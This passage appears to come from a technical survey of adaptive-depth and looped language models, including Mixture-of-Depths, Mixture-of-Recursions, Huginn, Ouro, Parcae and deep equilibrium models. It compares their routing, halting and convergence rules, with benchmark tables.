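A token that skips one block can still go through later ones, whereas a token that exits early skips all the remaining blocks. The best models used routing in only every other block and sent all tokens through the blocks in between. Each routed block processed *k* = 256 of 2,048 tokens, or 12.5%. Two consecutive blocks therefore do 1.125 blocks' worth of feedforward work instead of 2, or 44% less.

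Because *k* is fixed, the total computation and the size of every array are the same for every text of a given length, and engineers can plan the hardware around them. But a page of boilerplate gets as much computation as an equally long page of algebra, since the scoring layer can only divide up a fixed amount. CALM, by contrast, controls the loss of quality and uses more computation on harder text, but the total isn't known in advance, and tokens in a batch may have to wait for the slowest one.

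Choosing the top *k* also requires the whole text. After the first three words of the example, "rose" has the second-highest score and would get a place. It loses that place to "bridge", which does not exist yet when a model is generating the sentence. Raposo and colleagues tested two solutions:

- An extra training loss pushes the score, after a sigmoid, above 0.5 for tokens in the top *k* and below 0.5 for the others. During generation, a token goes through the block if its own value is above 0.5. The extra loss made the language-modelling objective about 0.2% to 0.3% worse.
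- A small separate network learns to predict whether a token will be in the top *k*. Its training does not affect the rest of the model.

These predictions were at least 97% accurate, and using them barely worsened the model's own predictions. The limit is no longer strict during generation, however, because more or fewer than *k* tokens can pass a yes-or-no test.

With equal training compute, a 220-million-parameter model with routing did slightly better than a standard transformer of the same size, and its training updates ran over 60% faster. Both took about the same total time to train because the routed model trained on more text. Larger routed models improved the training objective by up to 1.5% over the best standard model for the same compute. Choosing tokens at random gave drastically worse results, so the learned scores matter. The largest models tested had 3 billion parameters.

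### Mixture-of-Recursions: routing through a shared block

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied routing to a block that the model runs repeatedly with shared weights, so a token's route determines how many times it goes through the block. The first and last layers are separate from this block, and every token goes through them once.

In expert-choice routing, a scoring layer picks the top tokens before each step, as in Mixture-of-Depths. Tokens that are not picked take no further steps. With a cap of three steps, all tokens take the first, two thirds take the second and one third take the third, so tokens take two steps on average. This scheme also needs future tokens during training. Bae and colleagues found that the extra loss worked better than a separate predictor.

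In the other scheme, token-choice routing, the scoring layer runs once per token, before the first step, and scores every possible number of steps. The token takes the number with the highest score. If the scores for one, two and three steps are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the token takes two steps, regardless of the other tokens. This removes the problem with future tokens, but most tokens can end up with the same number of steps, so training needs a further penalty or correction to push towards an even split.

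These models are compared with standard and fixed-step ones, all trained with the same total compute. The losses are on held-out web text, and the accuracies are averages over six tests.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Average steps | Training tokens (billions) | Loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 315 | – | 20 | 2.782 | 42.3 |
| Fixed, 2 steps | 167 | 2 | 20 | 2.808 | 42.6 |
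| Fixed, 3 steps | 118 | 3 | 20 | 2.847 | 41.5 |
| Expert-choice, cap of 2 | 167 | 1.5 | 27 | 2.751 | 43.1 |
| Expert-choice, cap of 3 | 118 | 2 | 30 | 2.793 | 42.6 |
| Expert-choice, cap of 4 | 98 | 2.5 | 30 | 2.820 | 41.6 |
| Token-choice, cap of 3 | 118 | about 2 | 30 | 2.916 | 40.0 |

The expert-choice model with a cap of two had a lower loss than the standard transformer with about half the parameters. Some of the improvement came from training on more text, which was possible because each step took less computation. But when both models were trained on 20 billion tokens, it did slightly better (a loss of 2.775 and 42.9% accuracy) while using 25% less arithmetic and 19% less training time. The accuracy differences are small, and the models with higher caps did not match the standard transformer's loss.

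In a wider comparison with a cap of three, routed models did worse than standard ones at 135 million parameters, but matched or beat them in many cases from 360 million to 1.7 billion. These are the sizes of the standard models, and the routed ones had about a third as many parameters. With a cap of four, generation was up to 2.06 times as fast, with some loss of quality. That speedup also depends on larger batches and on software that fills the places of finished tokens with new ones.

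Token-choice routing did worse than giving every token three steps, even when trained on 50% more text. It is the scheme that could in principle use more computation on a hard text than on an easy one, but the scoring layer often struggled to spread tokens across the different numbers of steps, sometimes for nearly half of training. The pressure towards an even split also makes it harder for the amount of computation to vary with the text. Wu and colleagues describe both Mixture-of-Depths and Mixture-of-Recursions as having a computation budget fixed at training.

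## Looped language models: training one model to run at many depths

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Like Mixture-of-Recursions, it repeats only its middle layers, and it has no router or halting head. They randomly varied the number of repetitions during training, so the finished model works at many depths and its user can choose one. Ouro, from later in 2025, repeats its entire stack of layers. Most looped language models since then resemble one of these two.

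### Entry layers, a repeated core and exit layers

Huginn has eight distinct layers: two entry layers, a core of four, and two exit layers. With *r* steps, it computes

*e* = Entry(*x*)

*s*(0) = random numbers

*s*(*i*) = Core(*e*, *s*(*i* − 1)) for *i* = 1 to *r*

next-token probabilities = Exit(*s*(*r*))

Here *x* is the text, *e* is the output of the entry layers, and *s*(*i*) holds the hidden states of all tokens after step *i*. With 32 steps, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B has. Geiping and colleagues repeated the middle layers because earlier studies of ordinary transformers had found that these are largely interchangeable, while the first and last layers have distinct functions.

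The core receives *e* at every step. A learned matrix first merges the current state and *e*, each a list of 5,280 numbers per token, into a single list of 5,280. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which needs the data at every update, not just the first. If the core received *e* only once, it would have to preserve *e* in the state while also processing it.

The core receives *e* at every step, so the state can start as random numbers. Training then favours a core that reaches the same result from any starting point. The states of such a core settle as it runs, so extra steps should do little harm.

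Huginn also normalizes more than most transformers. Each layer rescales the hidden states before attention and before the feedforward network, and again after adding each one's output. Small models trained well with any arrangement of normalization, but the first two attempts at full size failed. In the first, the hidden states of all the tokens became nearly identical, because each step mixes the tokens a little and repeating it erased their differences. The second attempt normalized only before attention and the feedforward network. Its core learned early on to ignore the incoming state, so perplexity was the same after 32 steps as after one. The third attempt succeeded with the extra normalization and a much lower learning rate.

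### Sampled depths and shortened gradients

In sampled-depth training, the software draws a new number of steps for each batch of text. Huginn's distribution is

*z* = a draw from a normal distribution with mean ln 32 − 1/8 and standard deviation 1/2

*r* = 1 + a Poisson draw with mean e^*z*

The average draw is 33 steps. About half the draws are 29 or lower, but roughly one in twenty is above 65. The model is therefore trained to predict after few steps as well as after many. All processors use the same draw, because otherwise those with shorter runs would have to wait for the one with the longest.

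Training with 65 steps would normally require storing the intermediate results of 260 passes through core layers. Huginn's training backpropagates through only the last eight steps, or 32 passes, however many steps the model runs. The earlier steps only produce the state from which the last eight start. The entry layers still learn because their output enters each of those eight steps.

This shortcut ignores how the early steps affect the result. Ma (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, explains that this is more acceptable the closer the states come to a fixed point, where another step changes nothing, because the path to that point then matters less.

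The shortcut may also affect how much each step contributes. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) examined a looped chat model with 328 million parameters, trained with four steps on average and gradients through at most the last four. It measured how strongly maths examples in the training data influenced the model through each step. Almost all the influence came through the late steps, and the last step alone usually accounted for at least half. This was true however many steps the model ran, which suggests that the hidden state records how far through the steps the model is.

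### What Huginn gained from more steps

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on about 800 billion tokens, including a large share of code and mathematics, using up to 4,096 graphics processors on the Frontier supercomputer. The table shows Huginn's accuracy on school science questions (ARC-Easy), general knowledge (MMLU) and working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande).

| Steps | ARC-Easy (%) | MMLU (%) | WinoGrande (%) |
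|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 34.9 | 23.6 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 23.3 | 55.2 |
| 8 | 66.1 | 24.9 | 55.6 |
| 16 | 68.4 | 29.2 | 57.8 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 31.4 | 59.4 |

Huginn's performance depended most on repetition in school maths problems (GSM8K). It solved none of them with one step and 35% to 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the grading software read the answers. The paper also reports a jump from 49% to 65% between 16 and 32 steps on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The jump probably comes from a change in the scoring method, because a separate plot shows the HellaSwag score close to its peak after eight steps.

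The number of useful steps also grew with the amount of text in the prompt. On harder science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 steps with no worked examples, after about 20 with one, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

To find out how much of this came from looping, the researchers trained a second model that ran the core only once. After 180 billion training tokens each, the second model solved 1.8% of the maths problems and Huginn solved 9.0%. The two models had the same number of parameters and the same training data, but Huginn used far more computation.

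The core contains 1.5 billion parameters, so reusing it for 32 steps is equivalent to applying 48 billion, and the other layers bring the total to about 50 billion per token. At this depth Huginn was roughly as accurate as OLMo-7B, an ordinary model trained on three times as much text, but did about seven times as much arithmetic per token. OLMo 2, a later 7-billion-parameter model trained on better data, scored 60.6% on MMLU. Huginn showed that a looped model could be trained at this size, but because it was a single run on an untested mixture of data, it left open whether looping was a good use of the computation.

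### Ouro: four passes through the whole stack

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn. Ouro has no separate entry or exit layers, and the input enters only at the start. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48, and both run all their layers four times. Training always runs all four steps, and the loss covers the prediction after each one, weighted by a halting head much like PonderNet's.

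The researchers first planned on eight steps. During the first 3 trillion tokens, the loss repeatedly spiked and the gradients oscillated, probably because passing gradients through many repetitions amplifies small disturbances. The researchers then cut the number of steps to four, used larger batches and reduced the pull towards the prior. At the same point, they created the larger model by duplicating the smaller one's 24 layers, and trained both models further.

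Both models can run for more steps than they did in training. The last column below shows results on olympiad problems for a version of the larger model trained to write out its reasoning.

| Steps | 1.4B, MMLU (%) | 2.6B, MMLU (%) | 2.6B with written reasoning, OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
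| 6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 69.2 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 39.3 |

The second step brought most of the improvement, and the fourth added at most about a point. Past the fourth, accuracy fell slowly on MMLU but much faster on the olympiad problems, probably because the model writes thousands of tokens per answer there and small errors accumulate.

The gain from the second pass is large partly because the first pass's predictions are poor. Qwen2.5 1.5B, an ordinary model of similar size, scores 61% on MMLU in a single pass. Ouro spreads its computation over four passes, so its score after one does not indicate how well a 24-layer model could do without looping.

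The gains also varied by subject. Going from one step to four raised the smaller model's accuracy from 31% to 79% on elementary mathematics and from 24% to 58% on formal logic. Its accuracy on questions about global facts rose by only about 8% in relative terms.

### Equal parameters and equal arithmetic

Four steps take about as much computation as four passes through the model. Ouro 1.4B does roughly as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 5.5 billion parameters, and it has to do its 96 layer runs one after another. The "1.4B" is therefore a guide to how much memory the parameters take up, not how long the model takes to run.

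Zhu and colleagues compared Ouro with ordinary models released by other companies:

| Test | Ouro 1.4B, 4 steps (%) | Qwen3 1.7B (%) | Qwen3 4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67 | 62 | 73 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 71 | 54 | 71 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 79 | 70 | 73 |
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 82 | 26 | 60 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 74 | 67 | 77 |

Ouro did better on all five tests than the model closest to it in parameter count, and about as well overall as a 4-billion-parameter model, which has nearly three times as many parameters. The larger model does somewhat less arithmetic per token, so Ouro saves only memory. The models were also trained on different data. Ouro's last training stage included many worked solutions to maths and programming problems, which may explain much of its lead on MATH500.

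Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, removed the difference in data by training every model from scratch on the same 336 billion tokens. Each looped model stored 28 layers, with about 730 million parameters, and ran 112 layers per token. For comparison, they trained one ordinary model with 28 layers and another with 112 distinct layers and 2.9 billion parameters. One looped model repeated the whole stack four times, like Ouro. Another had 8 entry layers, a 12-layer core that ran eight times, and 8 exit layers. A third used the same layout but also gave the core the entry layers' output at every step.

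| Test | 28 layers, run once (%) | Whole stack, 4 steps (%) | 12-layer core, 8 steps (%) | Same core, input at every step (%) | 112 distinct layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts (TriviaQA) | 25.2 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 29.4 | 38.8 |
| MMLU | 39.9 | 46.3 | 47.3 | 49.8 | 54.9 |
| BBH | 34.4 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 54.9 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K | 29.1 | 55.0 | 62.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| MATH500 | 12.8 | 20.8 | 32.8 | 29.2 | 47.6 |
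| Programming (HumanEval+) | 21.3 | 29.9 | 28.7 | 34.2 | 42.1 |

Looping always improved on an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, but the model with 112 distinct layers did better on all of these tests for the same amount of arithmetic. The third looped model made up 95% of the difference between the two ordinary models on BBH and 87% on GSM8K, but only 31% on recall of facts. The larger ordinary model is therefore the better choice when there is enough memory for its 2.9 billion parameters. When there isn't, looping recovers a good part of the benefit of the extra parameters.

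The table also shows better results for Huginn's layout than for Ouro's, especially in mathematics. Supplying the input at every step helped most on tasks whose prompts contain examples or a specification, such as BBH and programming. It lowered the MATH500 score by 18 questions out of 500, which could be chance. Starting from random numbers did not consistently help, so that part of Huginn's design seems unnecessary.

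Looping did somewhat better in mixture-of-experts models. After training on 500 billion tokens, a Huginn-style model with 8 billion parameters outperformed a 112-layer model with four times as many parameters and the same amount of computation, both on GSM8K and on questions about a given passage. The two were level on MATH500.

### Storing facts and combining them

Zhu and colleagues tested whether looping lets a model store more information. They generated biographies of up to 500,000 fictional people, each with a gender, birth date, university, major and employer, and trained small models to memorize them. They used the probabilities each model assigned to the correct details to calculate how many bits it had stored. Models with 1 million to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, whether they ran their layers once or four times. At that rate, memorizing one person's details,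 which amount to about 48 bits, takes around 24 parameters.

A second test required the model to combine many values but know little. The model read an arithmetic expression such as (*a* × *b*) + (*c* − *d*), with all results taken modulo 23, and had to give the answer immediately. The test problems had 10, 16 or 24 operations.

| Model | Layers run | 10 operations (%) | 16 operations (%) | 24 operations (%) |
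|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, once | 2 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 layers, 6 times | 12 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 layers, once | 3 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 layers, 4 times | 12 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 layers, once | 6 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 layers, twice | 12 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 distinct layers | 12 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

On the longest expressions, a model that ran three layers four times solved 92% of the problems. A model with 12 distinct layers solved only 35%, though it used the same amount of computation and had four times as many layer parameters. Each figure is the best of three runs, but a gap that large is unlikely to be luck. Expressions repeat the same few operations. A looped model can learn each operation once, whereas a model with distinct layers has to learn it separately at every depth where it might need it.

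The third test combined both demands. The model had to memorize relations between 500 people and answer questions that chained three relations, one more than in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Bob?" Six layers run four times learned this from fewer examples than the same layers run once. They also learned faster than 24 distinct layers, although Zhu and colleagues caution that the 24-layer model may have been poorly tuned.

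This, together with the small recall gains that Huang and colleagues measured, is good evidence that looping helps a model use stored facts but hardly affects how many it can store. Saunshi and colleagues found the same pattern in their 4-layer and 24-layer models.

### Why loops become unstable

Ouro's loss spikes and Huginn's failed runs are typical of looped models. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced much of the problem to how the old state and the input enter each step. They write a step as

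*h*(*t* + 1) = *A* *h*(*t*) + *B* *e* + *R*(*h*(*t*), *e*)

where *h*(*t*) is the state, *A* and *B* are matrices, and *R* stands for everything that attention and the feedforward networks contribute. Without *R*, each step simply multiplies the old state by *A*. If *A* were the single number 1.1, the starting state would be 21 times as large after 32 steps. If it were 0.9, only 3% would remain.

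A matrix can stretch a state in some directions and shrink it in others, so the largest factor matters. In Huginn's design, training can push that factor to any value. Prairie and colleagues found that it reached 1 or more in the runs that broke down and stayed below 1 in those that did not. Their own model, Parcae, gives each of the state's numbers a separate factor

*a* = e^(−Δ × e^*α*)

where Δ is positive and training adjusts both Δ and *α*. Whatever their values, *a* lies between 0 and 1. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, up to 0.001. A looped model without this restriction broke down at every rate above 0.0002, and with Huginn's extra normalization at every rate above 0.0004.

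They also drew a separate number of steps for each text, instead of one for the whole batch. In a small model, this reduced the loss after one step from 8.99 to 3.38 and barely changed the loss after eight steps. With one draw per batch, the model had evidently been trained too little on short runs.

Sampling depths from a distribution as broad as Huginn's also has a drawback. Ma found that it leaves less training for the depth people will use. Ma's method adjusts the distribution during training based on how well the model predicts, while keeping the distribution from becoming too narrow. The method gave lower perplexity than Huginn's distribution at every model size tested, from 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters.

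### How many steps are worth training

Parcae runs the middle third of its layers eight times on average. With 1.3 billion parameters, it reached a perplexity of 11.42, compared with 11.95 for a standard transformer of the same size trained on the same text. A 770-million-parameter Parcae scored 25.1 on a collection of language tests, close to the standard 1.3-billion-parameter model's 25.5. But running a third of the layers eight times and the rest once is equivalent to about 3.3 passes through the whole model, so the smaller Parcae did nearly twice as much arithmetic per token as the standard model.

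Prairie and colleagues also studied how to divide a fixed amount of training computation between more steps and more text, with the number of parameters held constant. They found that both should increase as computation grows. Based on their fitted curves, the best use of ten times the computation is about 2.5 times as many steps and six times as much text.

Looping did not help at small compute budgets. A 140-million-parameter model given 2 × 10¹⁸ operations scored 9.0 on the language tests with the best number of steps and 10.5 without looping. With 32 times that budget, it scored 16.2 with looping and 15.0 without. The study did not include larger ordinary models given the same computation, so its results apply only to deciding when to loop a model whose size is already fixed.

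Once a model is trained, additional steps bring diminishing returns. Prairie and colleagues found that the loss after *T* steps follows

*L*(*T*) = *L*(∞) + *Z* e^(−*zT*/*μ*)

where *μ* is the average number of steps in training and *Z* and *z* are constants. The loss levels off near *T* = *μ*. Since *μ* divides *T*, a model trained with twice as many steps needs twice as many to come equally close to its best.

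Looping is more attractive when training text is scarce, because additional parameters then lead to overfitting. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models on 10 million words, a tiny amount by current standards. A model with one shared layer, trained with 16 steps, averaged 46.2 on three language tests, compared with 45.1 for the best standard transformer. Training with more steps lowered the average slightly. On 100 million words, a looped model with 404 million parameters did better on average than a standard one with 1.22 billion, but used much more computation.

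The recruitment company Boss Zhipin trained a looped model on 28 trillion tokens and settled on two steps. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that further steps improved the model only marginally, slowed training considerably and made it less stable, but gives no figures for this comparison. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit in large mixture-of-experts models, where more steps can even make the results worse. It attributes this to hidden states that grow with every step and routers that keep choosing the same experts. Its remedy is to limit the size of each update, supply the input again at every step and give each step its own router.

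These step counts are hard to compare because a step can contain any number of layers. Each of Nanbeige's two steps is a pass through the entire model, while each of Huginn's 32 steps is a pass through four layers. Ouro's results only partly fit the Nanbeige finding, since Ouro's third pass still added about six points on MMLU. The best number of steps probably depends on how many layers the loop contains and how much text the model is trained on, but nobody has yet varied both at the scale of trillions of tokens.

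### Converting existing models

Boss Zhipin's researchers also tried adding a loop to a finished model, which would avoid the expense of pretraining a new one, but found that training with the loop from the start worked significantly better. They suggest that the layers need to adapt to repeated use throughout training.

*Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for Qwen3.5-0.8B, an ordinary pretrained model. After conversion and 100 billion more tokens of training, its loss was lower than a comparable baseline's on all 11 kinds of text tested, and it learned about 1.4 times as much per token. The two findings are compatible, because conversion can improve an existing model even if a developer doing a full training run would do better to include the loop from the beginning.

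### Released models

By late 2026, looped models with published designs ranged from about a billion parameters to 750 billion:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Repeated part | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2025 | 3.5 billion | 4 middle layers | Chosen by the user, about 32 in training |
| Ouro | 2025 | 1.4 and 2.6 billion | Whole stack | Up to 4 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | July 2026 | 3 billion, plus token vectors | Whole stack | 2 |
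| GLM-5.4 | November 2026 | 750 billion | A block of middle layers | 2 |

GLM-5.4, the flagship model of the Chinese company Z.ai, is by far the largest of these models. Maier (2026) reports in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that Z.ai compares its abilities to those of models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but published no benchmark scores when it announced the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was also rumoured to use a loop. Raschka (2026) discussed the rumours in September, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, and described them as unconfirmed.

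The two newest models in the table use the loop to get more out of their parameters, and run it twice for every token, easy or hard. Of the four models, only Ouro has a trained halting head, although Huginn can also stop early when its predictions stop changing.

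## Choosing the stopping step: learned gates and convergence tests

A looped language model can choose a stopping step for each token with a trained halting head, often called a gate, or with a simple test, such as whether the last step changed the prediction. These tests need no training, so a halting head is worth training only if it outperforms them. In the comparisons published so far, it seldom outperforms them by much.

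### Ouro's first stage: training the head with the model

After step *t*, Ouro's halting head outputs λ(*t*), a token's chance of stopping at that point. As in PonderNet, these outputs determine a halting distribution, *p*(1) to *p*(4). Ouro uses PALBERT's Q-exit rule, which stops the token once the values of *p* so far sum to at least *q*.

Zhu and colleagues trained the head in two stages. During pretraining, the head learns together with the rest of the model, and its halting distribution weights the losses of the four steps. If the loss has no other term, nearly all the probability ends up on the last step. Later steps usually predict slightly better, so gradient descent moves probability towards them. Their losses then count for more, so training improves those steps further and moves still more probability to them.

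To prevent this, the loss for each token rewards a spread-out distribution:

loss = *p*(1)*L*(1) + … + *p*(4)*L*(4) − β*H*

*H* = −(*p*(1) ln *p*(1) + … + *p*(4) ln *p*(4))

*H* is the entropy of the distribution, which is 0 when one step has all the probability and ln 4, or 1.39, when each of the four steps has a quarter. The divergence from a uniform prior is ln 4 − *H*, so rewarding entropy pulls the distribution towards that prior. PonderNet's geometric prior favours early steps. Zhu and colleagues chose a uniform prior so that the preferred depth would depend only on the difficulty of the input.

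For fixed losses, this formula is smallest when *p*(*t*) is proportional to e^(−*L*(*t*)/β). Suppose a token's losses at the four steps are 3.00, 2.60, 2.50 and 2.48. Without the entropy term, the best distribution puts all the probability on step 4. With β at 0.05, its value for most of Ouro's training, step 4 gets 57%, step 3 gets 38% and step 2 gets 5%.

But this loss doesn't penalize extra steps. If all four steps predict a token equally well, the distribution that minimizes the loss assigns each step a probability of one quarter. With *q* = 0.5, the token then runs two steps even though one would be enough.

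### Ouro's second stage: training the head alone

The second stage does put a price on steps. Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the head, using the amount by which each step had lowered the loss on a token:

*I*(*t*) = max(0, *L*(*t* − 1) − *L*(*t*))

*w*(*t*) = σ(50 × (*I*(*t*) − 0.005))

The label *w*(*t*) is the target for 1 − λ(*t*), the head's probability of continuing after step *t*. Training minimizes

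−(*w*(*t*) ln(1 − λ(*t*)) + (1 − *w*(*t*)) ln λ(*t*))

averaged over tokens and over the steps from the second onwards. An improvement of 0.1 gives a label of 0.99, and an improvement of 0.005 gives 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues describe labels near 0 as the signal to stop, but with these constants the label cannot fall below 0.44, its value when a step brings no improvement. Such a step therefore trains the head to stop with a probability of only 56%, and whether the model stops then depends on the choice of *q*. The labels are also greedy, so if step 2 does not help with a token but step 3 would help a lot, the label after step 2 still slightly favours stopping.

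### AdaPonderLM: a separate head for each step

*AdaPonderLM* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the halting decision during pretraining without a prior. It builds on PonderLM, a looped model. After each pass through the network, PonderLM averages the vectors of all the tokens in its vocabulary, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and adds the result to the token's input vector for the next pass.

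AdaPonderLM multiplies that addition by the output of a small two-layer halting head. A low output means stop, the opposite of Ouro's convention. Once a token's output falls below 0.0001, the token halts permanently, and other tokens keep using its last keys and values.

The model first trains with no pressure to halt. The loss then includes the average of the lowest 10% of head outputs, which pushes those outputs towards zero. This percentage largely determines how much computation the model saves, and the head determines where the savings occur. Without this restriction, training tended to prune either every token or none. Training was also unstable when all the steps shared a single head, with either almost no tokens halting or all of them halting at the first step. Other researchers found similar extremes with ACT.

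AdaPonderLM matched PonderLM's perplexity at 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters with 5% to 8% less arithmetic. It used 3.7 to 3.8 times the arithmetic of a single pass, compared with 4 times for PonderLM. Its average accuracy on nine tests was slightly lower. Without worked examples in the prompt, the 2.8-billion-parameter version scored 59.6%, compared with 60.4% for PonderLM at the same size.

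The head assigned more steps to harder tokens. Tokens that halted at the second step had an average loss of about 1.0, and those that halted at the fourth had about 2.5. The head's own halting schedule also gave a lower loss than a uniform or geometric schedule with the same computation. But the head's outputs determined which tokens halted under all three schedules, so this experiment did not compare the head with a simple rule.

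Halting compares less favourably with fixed steps. In a 70-million-parameter model capped at five steps, halting about 10% of tokens gave a loss of 2.729. PonderLM had a loss of 2.725 with five steps for every token and 2.728 with four. If halting removed a tenth of the steps, the adaptive model averaged about 4.5 steps per token, so using four steps for every token gave about the same loss with less computation.

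### Stopping when a step changes little

Simple exit rules come in two kinds. A confidence rule, like the ones used for early exit, stops computation when the current prediction looks certain. A convergence rule stops it when the latest step has barely changed the prediction or the hidden state.

After each step, Huginn calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new next-token probabilities and the previous ones, and it stops when the divergence falls below 0.0005. If only two tokens were possible, a shift in one token's probability from 60% to 61% would give a divergence of about 0.0002 and pass the test, while a shift from 60% to 62% would give about 0.0008 and fail.

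Although Huginn was not trained to decide when to stop, its score on a conversation benchmark fell only from 5.63 to 5.56 with this rule. Geiping and colleagues also found that questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more steps on average than questions about high school mathematics. Starting each token from the previous token's final state, instead of from random numbers, saved another one or two steps.

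To get a prediction, Huginn has to run its two exit layers and the output layer. Testing after every step therefore adds two layer runs to the core's four. Measuring how far the hidden state has moved is much cheaper:

‖*s*(*i*) − *s*(*i* − 1)‖ < τ

Geiping and colleagues found that the hidden states of many tokens converged, but others orbited or drifted steadily in one direction. An orbiting state might never pass a strict distance test, even if the prediction made from it hardly changes. With a loose threshold, the test can stop the computation while the state is still orbiting.

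*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) proposed comparing successive movements instead. If Δ(*k*) is the movement at step *k*, its rule stops when ‖Δ(*k*) − Δ(*k* − 1)‖ is below τ twice in a row. In a 12-layer model with three separate loops, loosening τ from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds and barely affected perplexity. The distance rule lost quality once τ passed 0.001, while the divergence rule kept its quality but was slower.

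Measurements by Pappone and colleagues make it doubtful that their rule detects when the turning has become steady, as they argue. The cosine of the angle between successive movements was about 0.5 to 0.65. At such angles, the difference between two movements of equal length is 0.84 to 1 times as long as each movement. The new rule and the distance rule therefore measure nearly the same quantity, and the requirement to pass twice in a row may explain much of the improvement.

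*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) shows most clearly how quickly tokens settle. Logan trained a Huginn-style model with 57 million parameters and eight steps on average, then counted a token as still changing if its prediction diverged from the previous step's by more than 0.001.

| Step | Average divergence | Tokens still changing (%) |
|---|---|---|
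| 2 | 0.39 | 99.8 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 96.3 |
| 6 | 0.0037 | 72.7 |
| 7 | 0.0014 | 33.0 |
| 8 | 0.00054 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 0.0000085 | 0.1 |

Logan then froze the model and compared a divergence rule like Huginn's with a trained halting head. The head was a single layer that learned to predict from the current state whether the most probable token would still change. These are the losses at equal average numbers of steps:

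| Average steps | Same steps for every token | Divergence rule | Trained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.272 | 3.231 | 3.385 |
| 5 | 3.199 | 3.192 | 3.268 |
| 7 | 3.192 | 3.189 | 3.210 |

Logan reports that the divergence rule matched the quality of eight steps with an average of 4.94, while the trained head needed 7.99. Choosing the number of steps per token contributed little to the reduction from eight steps to 4.94, because using five steps for every token already came within 0.01 of the eight-step loss of 3.189. Choosing per token helped more at an average of three steps.

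The halting head did worse than giving every token the same number of steps. It had less information than the divergence rule because it received only one state at a time. Its labels also recorded changes in the top token instead of improvements in the loss. The result comes from one small model and one training run, so it is weak evidence against halting heads in general.

### Deep equilibrium models

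A convergence rule stops near a fixed point, a state that another step would leave unchanged. Deep equilibrium models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, introduced, define the network's output as that fixed point:

*z*\* = *f*(*z*\*, *x*)

Here *x* is the input and *f* is a block of layers with shared weights. If the steps converge, the output is the state the block would reach after infinitely many steps.

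A simple block might handle a single number and compute *f*(*z*, *x*) = *cz* + *x*. If *c* is between 0 and 1, the fixed point is *x*/(1 − *c*), and each step multiplies the remaining distance to it by *c*. Covering 99.5% of the distance takes 8 steps if *c* is 0.5 and 51 if *c* is 0.9. In a real network, the number of steps depends on the input as well as on the parameters, as *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes.

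The software can use a standard equation solver to find the point where *f*(*z*, *x*) − *z* is zero, rather than take these steps one by one. The solver uses earlier attempts to estimate where to look next, and stops when the difference falls below a tolerance or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. Bai and colleagues solved for all the tokens in a text together, so the amount of computation could vary between texts but not between tokens in the same text.

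Training needs only the fixed point, not the path to it. In the example, differentiating both sides of *z*\* = *cz*\* + *x* with respect to *c* gives

d*z*\*/d*c* = *z*\*/(1 − *c*)

With *x* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, the fixed point is 2 and the gradient is 4. A real network has a matrix in place of 1 − *c*, but the same method applies, and the software does not have to store the intermediate steps.

On Wikipedia text, a deep equilibrium transformer reached a perplexity of 24.2, compared with 24.3 for a 16-layer transformer with about as many parameters. It used 2.7 gigabytes of memory in training, compared with 8.5 for the 16-layer model, but deep equilibrium transformers took 2.8 times as long to train as an 18-layer transformer and 1.8 times as long to run. The solver also needed more iterations as training went on.

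Later results favoured simpler methods. *Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023) found that networks with ordinary repeated layers could be faster and more accurate than deep equilibrium models at classifying small photographs. Huginn's training also does not require a fixed point.

Once the model reaches a fixed point, further steps would not change its answer, so a convergence rule can save steps without any loss compared with running longer. But the model can also converge on a wrong answer, so convergence doesn't show that it has solved the problem.

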